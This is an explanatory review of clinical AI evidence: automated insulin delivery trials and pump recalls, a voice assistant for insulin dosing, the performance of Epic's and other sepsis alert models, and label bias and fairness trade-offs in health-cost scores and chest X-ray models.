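The main early evidence comes from *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), which enrolled 168 people aged 14 to 71. Everyone had a sensor and a pump, and for 112 of them Control-IQ also adjusted the insulin. In that group, time in range, the share of the day spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% for the other 56.

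The gain is almost two and a half hours a day, and it came from the automation, since both groups had similar equipment. The algorithm group also spent less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the algorithm group developed ketoacidosis. All 168 people finished the trial, which was the longest randomized closed-loop study up to then, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. Six months with 112 people using the algorithm is too little to measure rare harms.

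Researchers have since extended the approach to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomized trials with 786 participants and found that time in range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. This isn't directly comparable with the 10 points in the 2019 trial, because the control groups here used conventional insulin delivery, so some of the benefit may have come from the added equipment.

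Fully closed loops also remove the need to enter meals. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, a crossover trial in which participants tried both treatments, time in range was 66% with the automated system and 32% with standard insulin therapy. An earlier trial by the same Cambridge group tested full automation in 26 people on dialysis, who are harder to treat. Their time in range was 53%, compared with 38% on conventional therapy, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. The one severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

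Type 1 diabetes is harder. Lal and colleagues wrote in a January 2026 review that no commercial system was cleared for use without meal announcements. Some people already skip these announcements by using OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm developed by people with diabetes and their families. In the CLOSE-IT trial, adults with type 1 diabetes used an OpenAPS-based system for 12 weeks, then half stopped announcing meals for another 12. Time in range was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements (confidence interval, 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. These results are preliminary, and one of the review's authors is affiliated with OpenAPS. Users who don't announce meals must still manage exercise and equipment failures.

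Not everyone can benefit equally. Lal and colleagues report that many users of commercial systems miss the recommended glucose targets, especially young people who struggle to enter every meal, and that social disadvantage can make this worse. A system that doesn't require meal entries might help these people most. But OpenAPS has more settings than any other system, and few specialists know how to adjust them. A patient also needs a steady supply of sensors and pump parts.

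### When a safety feature causes the injury

In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps and placed it in its most serious category. The pumps could signal a blockage when there was none and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America (2026), relaying the agency's notice, lists 1,248 reported serious injuries and no deaths as of October 28. That is a large number for a safety feature, but a count of reports does not give the risk per user.

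The dosing algorithm was not at fault. If the tube is blocked, no insulin gets through anyway, and a loud alarm is the right response. But a false alarm stops a working pump, perhaps while its owner is asleep. Another fault in the same model made the software wrongly detect a motor failure and stop delivery, and MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries from it. Briefly stopping insulin is a safe response to predicted low glucose, but a prolonged stop is dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes.

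Other faults did affect dosing. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in how the software filled gaps in the sensor data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of a gap, the pump could misjudge the trend and give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn the automation off and let the pump follow their preset profile. That recall covered only 85 Mobi pumps. According to RegDataLab (2025), a less serious recall in 2025 covered 122,958 pumps whose software could give an unexpected automatic correction dose.

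### A voice assistant for type 2 diabetes

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day. Finding the right dose takes repeated small changes, but clinic visits are often three to six months apart. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a smart speaker could make these changes at home.

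A clinician first chose each patient's starting dose, target range and rules for raising or lowering the dose. The patient then spoke to Amazon's Alexa for about two minutes a day, reporting that morning's glucose and recent insulin use and hearing how much insulin to inject. Alexa handled the conversation, but fixed rules from medical guidelines set the dose. Nobody approved individual dose changes, though clinicians could watch the data and alter the plan.

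The trial enrolled 32 adults at four Stanford clinics and followed them for eight weeks. The 16 with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the optimal dose. Fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it during the trial, so their median was more than 56 days. By the end, 13 of the 16 people with the assistant had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 with usual care.

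The trial shows that the assistant helped, but it had too few participants to show by how much. The confidence interval for the difference in glucose control runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. Glucose also got worse in the usual-care group, which may exaggerate the benefit, and patients reported most of the data themselves. The trial shows much less about safety. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but zero cases among 16 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17% over eight weeks.

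The benefit probably came from frequent adjustment. Patients with the assistant had an average of 7.3 automated dose changes, while those with usual care had 1.6 changes. A nurse who phoned every day and applied the same rules might have done as well. A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't necessarily add any benefit. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of ABC4D, a dose adviser that adapts its suggestions using past cases. ABC4D did no better than an ordinary calculator, and patients accepted 79% of its meal doses, compared with 94% of the calculator's.

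### Why fast feedback makes autonomy easier to justify

Autonomy is easier to justify for an insulin pump than for software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, even though an insulin overdose can kill someone overnight and retinopathy usually takes years to damage sight. The pump's mistakes tend to show up in the next few glucose readings, and later doses can partly make up for them, so the pump can keep the patient safe even if every forecast is somewhat wrong. Screening software has to be right when the clinic receives the diagnosis, because if it wrongly clears a patient, the error lasts at least until the next exam.

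Feedback also makes the pump easier to test, since the sensor that guides the dose records its effect on glucose. But a faulty sensor would distort both the treatment and the trial's results. Researchers therefore also measure HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, and it improved in the 2019 trial too.

This argument applies only where a reliable measurement arrives before serious harm does, each adjustment is small, and the fallback continues the patient's treatment. The voice assistant also met these conditions, though it got only one reading a day. An AI system now handles prescription renewals in Utah, but many renewals provide no such quick measurement.

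Large language models, the text-trained AI behind current chatbots, lack most of these protections. Engineers can cap an insulin dose because it is a single number, but they cannot set a similar limit on written advice. Telling someone that their chest pain is probably indigestion can do all its harm at once, and no sensor will show five minutes later that the advice was wrong. Engineers also cannot simulate everything a patient might type, as they can the full range of glucose readings for a pump. A chatbot has no equivalent of the basal rate to fall back on. It can refer the patient to a clinician, but only if one is available.

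A developer could keep some of the protection by having a language model talk with the patient while fixed rules set the dose. Nayak and colleagues expect recent language models to make such assistants more engaging. The rules would still limit each change, but they would depend on the model recording the patient's answers correctly. If it recorded a morning glucose of 80 as 180, the rules could raise the dose for someone who didn't need more insulin.

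## Hospital sepsis alarms that failed outside the laboratory

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. It puts the number of adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year.

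Sepsis is hard to recognize. Fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes, and doctors often know for certain only afterwards that a patient had it. But hospital records already contain most of the warning signs, so a program could in principle monitor every patient around the clock and alert staff early.

The best-known program of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals. The first version, released in 2018, multiplies each input (such as age, laboratory results and medication orders) by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches the threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert appears in the record. A doctor or nurse then decides what to do, so the model is A1, advisory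 decision support. A false alarm can't harm the patient unless somebody acts on it, but it takes up staff time.

### The test at Michigan

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis.

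The data covered 319 days, so the model flagged about 22 new patients a day, 19 of whom did not have sepsis. Staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have had to check eight to find one case. Clinicians were already treating most of those cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged. If each check takes ten minutes, staff would need more than six hours of checks for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

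Six hours of checking is worthwhile if it saves a life, but many staff don't keep checking after dozens of false alarms. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the Michigan study, arguing that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. The researchers had used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of cases, would have missed even more. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.63.

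### Why the model looked better than it was

Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the company had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides used different definitions.

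Some of the model's inputs made this worse. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an antibiotic order is a strong sign of sepsis. A model that uses these orders can score well by reflecting what the doctor already suspects, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance depended on timing. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the later predictions. The strictest evaluation kept only predictions made before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is).

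| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest count, the model's positive predictive value was 5%, about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random.

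The strictest count may slightly understate the model's performance, since a doctor can order a lactate test without firmly suspecting sepsis. Early predictions also rely on less data. To check this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, so the lack of data explains only part of its drop. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so most alerts were unlikely to give them new information.

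Performance also varied between hospitals. In a comparison of nine, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, which have the most to gain from a good alarm.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company replaced the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, trained the model on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and let each hospital retrain it on its own patients. The definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Researchers identify a suspected infection from records of a culture and antibiotics.

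Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original model at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. Yet more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

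The new figures exclude patients who already met the sepsis criteria in the first hour but had no blood count result, because the model cannot make reliable predictions that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total, though a warning could hardly have come much sooner for people who arrived that ill. Sepsis-3 also counts patients as not having had sepsis if nobody noticed it and they never got a culture or antibiotics, and these are the patients who most need an alarm.

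False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the usual way of scoring such models hides these false alarms. They ran the general version of Epic's model, without local retraining, at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second method showed 24 false alerts for each true one.

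The first method favors the model because it ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier. The model also had less time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, who stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the number of alerts. But in the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital that mutes alerts needs to test the model with the muting switched on.

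### Local validation, silent trials and drift monitoring

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. The four health systems needed it even though each had retrained the model. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more of its septic patients.

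Hospitals also need to check the definition of sepsis locally. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The share with sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, depending on the definition, and the AUROC of the second version of Epic's model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUROC was highest for the definition that the fewest patients met, but only about 7% of the patients flagged at the chosen setting met it. All three definitions may miss the moment when help is most useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicts that onset three hours ahead could therefore still alert doctors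 four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

The Massachusetts study was a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but nobody treating them saw the results. The hospitals retrained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and stays, then ran it for over five months in 2024. At a balanced threshold, it flagged 21% of patients and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis, which is close to the rate in the 2021 Michigan test, but the old model tested there caught only 33% of cases.

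Hiding the alerts from staff during a trial also prevents them from influencing the results. Once alerts are live, a doctor may respond to one by ordering a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the Sepsis-3 definition. The alarm then appears correct partly because it went off. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis did not rise after the new model went live. However, a silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts or whether patients will benefit.

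After launch, hospitals need to watch for drift, a distribution shift that builds up gradually in one place. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week for five months and found no decline. Such checks are harder with a live alarm, because the alarm changes both the treatment and the records used to judge its performance.

### A model that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, can abstain. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to mark unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of giving them a risk score. It does this through conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares each new case with a collection of past ones. The model repeats these steps every hour:

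1. It takes the patient's latest vital signs and laboratory results and gives older measurements less weight. A fresh value counts in full. At the setting from which training starts, a day-old value counts for 54%.
2. A neural network condenses this information into a shorter list of numbers, H.
3. The model compares H with two reference sets from its training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases. The developers chose these cases for having fairly complete data and for being ones that the model predicted well.
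4. It calculates how strange each case is compared with the others: η_i = −Σ cos(H_i, H_j), summed over every other case j. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same pattern and falls as they diverge, so a higher η means a stranger case.
5. For each set, it works out what share of the M reference cases are at least as strange as the new one: p = (number of cases with η_i ≥ η_new) / M.
6. If p is above 0.05 for either set, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise the case is indeterminate.

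Suppose the septic and non-septic reference sets each contain 1,000 cases, and a faulty connection has filled a patient's record with impossible readings. Only 12 septic and 30 non-septic cases are as strange as this one, so the p values are 0.012 and 0.03 and the model gives no score. If 200 of the non-septic cases had been as strange, p for that set would have been 0.20 and the model would have calculated a risk. That risk could still be high, because the comparison tests only whether the patient's data resemble the reference cases.

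Conformal prediction protects against only one kind of error, because the model can still make a wrong prediction about a familiar case. The model rejected 14% to 25% of hourly readings, not the 5% that its 0.05 cut-off might suggest, presumably in part because real records are messier than the selected reference cases.

In intensive care at a second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Some of the gain may come from COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements, which the plain network lacked. The reported positive predictive values of the two models were almost the same (24.3% and 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference in false alarms.

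The model seems to have missed few sepsis cases by abstaining. In a typical group of patients, it rejected every reading from the critical period for only about 1% of those with sepsis. But Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result, though they suggest ordering more laboratory tests in some cases. As in eye screening, the danger is that staff might treat "no result" as "no disease".

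A hospital can also monitor drift by tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week. It can do this without waiting to learn who had sepsis, and a sudden rise would suggest that the patients or the data had changed. A later version of the system adds a large language model for patients with inconclusive risk scores. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, it considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis.

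### Whether the alarms save lives

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. Its alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month on average. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4%. The estimated reduction in mortality was therefore 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives saved.

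More than half of that benefit comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The prediction may be right, since it accounted for the season and how ill the patients were, but there was no comparison group from the same months to check it against. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

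A before-and-after study can also mislead if the alarm makes staff look harder for sepsis and find milder cases, because the death rate then falls even if nobody's treatment improves. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Winter could explain the increase, and patients' organ-failure scores at the onset of sepsis were no lower, which is evidence against a shift to milder cases. The alarm more likely helped by speeding up treatment, because patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. The study did not measure harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

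The version of Johns Hopkins' Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* sends an alert only after a sign of organ failure, which reduces false alarms but gives clinicians less warning. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of its alerts, whereas staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they assessed.

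The main outcome study of TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients did better when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that, among high-risk patients, prompt confirmation was associated with mortality 4.5 percentage points lower after adjustment. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

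Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study tested the effect of responding to an alert, not the effect of having the system. Clinicians may confirm alerts fastest when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival regardless of the software. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but hospital records rarely show how busy a nurse was.

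Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they have been small. Boussina and colleagues describe one with 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and time in hospital. In a Thai hospital trial that randomized groups of patients, 68.4% of septic patients with an alert got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without one. But the median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with an alert and 50 without. If an hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, saving four minutes would make almost no difference to survival.

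The third trial used Epic's own sepsis score. In 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an alert in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the others. Apparently, a weak predictor can help when its alerts reach someone who can get the drug to the patient. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from the pharmacist, and a simpler trigger might have worked as well.

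## A cost-based health score and X-ray models that served some groups worse

Epic's first sepsis model learned from billing codes, which were a poor record of who had sepsis. Similarly, a widely used health score used cost as a stand-in for illness, which made it unfair to Black patients even though it predicted cost well.

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one commercial score at a large academic hospital. The score used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care over the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred anyone above the 55th to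 their own doctor, who considered whether it would suit them.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same offer.

The reason was that Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes such lower spending to unequal access to care. The score predicted cost accurately. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so a developer who checked only the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

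Black patients made up about 12% of the people studied and 17.7% of those automatically put forward for the programme, so they looked over-represented and a simple count would not have raised suspicion. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share of those put forward to 46.5%.

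### Label bias

In machine learning, the label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines label bias as the use of a biased stand-in for the outcome developers care about.

As an invented example, suppose a programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000 a year. Each chronic condition costs $2,500 a year to treat in group A. Group B gets less care for the same illness, so each condition costs $2,000. Both groups have 1,000 members and are equally ill:

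| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with four conditions | 60 | 60 |
| Their yearly cost | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| People with five conditions | 40 | 40 |
| Their yearly cost | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| People accepted | 100 | 40 |

This model predicts cost perfectly, yet the programme using it turns away 60 people in group B who are as ill as people it accepts from group A. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because there is no prediction error to reduce. If the programme instead accepted everyone with four or more conditions, it would take 100 people from each group.

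Obermeyer and colleagues tested the same remedy on real records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the score's manufacturer, which found the same bias in its national data on about 3.7 million patients. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

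The change greatly improved the ranking without needing a new kind of data, but the study did not follow patients to see whether those who moved up the list became healthier. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also points out that the main findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical center.

Illness may not be the ideal thing to predict either. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the study, its key assumption is that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. But a patient with six advanced diseases may gain little from another nurse, while someone with two badly managed ones could avoid a hospital stay with that help. To predict benefit directly, a developer would need data on how similar patients did with and without the programme, ideally from a randomized trial.

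How often people use health care can distort a model's inputs as well as its target. The bias checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to stroke, but all appear in the records of people who see doctors often. A model like this could perform differently for people who rarely see a doctor.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

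The health score's use of cost was a visible choice that an outsider could question. Unfairness is harder to locate in image models, because the input is only a picture and the label is a diagnosis.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested models that detect disease in chest X-rays, mainly for underdiagnosis, where the model labels a sick person healthy. Across three large collections of X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources, the models consistently underdiagnosed under-served groups, such as female patients, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status. This error matters most when software decides whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, because a sick patient wrongly labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

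The labels in these collections are imperfect. Software extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists overlooked more disease in one group, more of that group's labels would be wrong, and testing the model against those labels would not reveal the errors. The measured gaps between groups could then be too small or too large.

Newer vision-language models have not solved the problem. They learn from images paired with written reports, so a user can ask about a disease in words without needing a model trained for it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that such models underdiagnosed marginalized groups more than board-certified radiologists did. In the largest collection, the rate at which the model wrongly classified an X-ray as clear differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and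 women aged 18 to 40. The gaps tended to be larger for combinations of age, sex and race than for any of these alone, so auditing sex and age separately can miss the worst-served patients.

Language models that read only text raise the same concern more directly, because a patient's notes often state their race, sex or insurance. In principle, researchers can easily test for it by submitting the same case twice, changing only the patient's stated race, and comparing the advice. This test is much harder with an X-ray because nobody can edit race out of the image.

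### How models infer race and take shortcuts

Models can infer race from medical images even though radiologists cannot. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes research by Banerjee and colleagues in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, and kept doing so on data from other places. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. The models could predict race even when the images were so degraded that human experts could not recognize them as medical images. A doctor looking at the same scan therefore cannot tell whether race influenced the model's answer.

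This ability is a problem if a disease model uses it as a shortcut. Shortcut learning means relying on a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no clinical basis. For example, if one of two hospitals treats sicker patients, a model can learn to recognize that hospital's X-rays and predict a higher probability of disease for all of them. It will look accurate at those two hospitals even if it has learned little about lungs.

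A demographic shortcut works the same way. Suppose most of the older people in the training data have an enlarged heart and few of the younger ones do. A model that can estimate age from the image can use that estimate to raise the probability for older patients and lower it for younger ones. This improves its average accuracy, but it will miss more younger patients who have an enlarged heart.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether disease models take such shortcuts. They trained models to detect three conditions in chest X-rays, or to recognize an X-ray with no finding. They then froze the part of each model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, race or sex from those numbers. The classifier was able to do so, which means the disease models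 had kept this information even though they weren't trained to.

A model can encode demographic information without using it, so the researchers trained many versions and compared them. Versions that encoded more about age, race or sex also had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the combinations they highlighted. The gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Demographic shortcuts are a good explanation, especially because training methods that suppress the demographic information also shrank the gaps, though correlations across models do not prove cause.

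Skin-lesion models can also fail simply because they were trained on too few pictures of dark skin. Redness is less visible on dark skin, and melanoma in darker-skinned people more often appears on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. A model trained almost entirely on pale skin has few examples of these patterns to learn from. If the test pictures come from the same source, the overall result will hide the weakness. Suppose a model detects 90% of 950 melanomas on light skin and 60% of 50 on dark skin. Its overall sensitivity is 88.5%, which looks fine even though the model misses 40% of the melanomas on dark skin.

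Fifty pictures are also too few to measure the problem well, since the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from about 46% to 74%. An audit by skin tone requires a record of the skin tone in each picture. Yang and colleagues also tested models on skin images, comparing patients by age and sex.

Adding pictures can create a new shortcut if the developer is careless about where they come from. If most of the extra pictures of dark skin came from a cancer clinic, the model could learn to treat dark skin itself as a sign of cancer. The collection also needs pictures of harmless lesions on dark skin, preferably taken with the same cameras.

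### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

Before correcting a model, a developer has to decide what counts as fair. One definition is equal error rates, meaning that the model has the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate in every group. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags (100% minus the specificity). Another definition is calibration within each group, not just on average.

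Both sound like minimum requirements. But when a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot meet both. The simplest way to see this is with positive predictive value, which plays the part of calibration when a model gives only a yes or a no. Suppose that a positive result means an 80% chance of disease in both groups, and that the model finds 80% of the cases in both:

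| | Group A, 20% prevalence | Group B, 40% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 320 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 13% |

A healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, although nobody has treated the groups differently. The result follows from a formula:

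false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

PPV is the positive predictive value. If sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups, only the last fraction differs, and it rises with prevalence, from 0.25 at 20% to 0.67 at 40%. To bring group B's false-positive rate down to 5% and still find 320 cases, the model could wrongly flag only 30 people. A positive result would then mean a 91% chance of disease in group B and 80% in group A, so doctors would have to interpret the same result differently in each group.

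Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) give the general proofs, both in Data Responsibly's *Fairness reader 2024* (2024). Chouldechova's paper is about predicting which offenders will commit another crime, but the same arithmetic applies to medicine. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model makes no mistakes.

Yang and colleagues found this conflict in their models for recognizing a clear X-ray. Models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration. The correlation was −0.85 when they compared age groups and −0.64 when they compared races.

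Which definition to prefer depends on how the prediction is used. A surgeon who discusses a 20% risk with a patient needs that number to be accurate for patients like her, so calibration matters most. In screening, the worst outcome is that the software sends a sick person home, so there is a good case for putting equal sensitivity first. Neither definition protects against a bad label, though. The cost-based score was roughly calibrated for both races, but it predicted cost instead of how sick patients were.

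### Which corrections have evidence behind them

Changing the target a model is trained to predict has some of the best evidence, because it produced an 84% reduction in bias with the cost-based score. It works only where the target was the problem and a better one is available. For an X-ray model that already predicts the right disease, more careful labels may be the only improvement of this kind.

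The most common recommendation is to train on more varied data, but the evidence for it is mixed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found underdiagnosis even in the collection that combined several sources, so variety alone was not enough. Yang and colleagues tried an easier alternative, showing the model existing images from under-represented groups more often during training, and this narrowed the gaps in some cases. But repeating the same images adds no information about what disease looks like in those patients, so it is a weak test of how much collecting new images could help.

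Another option is to keep the same model and set a different threshold for each group. The 2025 test of vision-language models gives some reason to expect this to work. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, as if the model were applying a stricter threshold to them. Lowering the threshold for those groups would catch more disease but cause more false alarms. Separate thresholds would not help a group in which the model is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

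Separate thresholds also have a drawback in principle. If the scores are well calibrated, two patients with the same risk would get different treatment because of their group. The clinic must also know each patient's group, which is easy for age but contentious for race.

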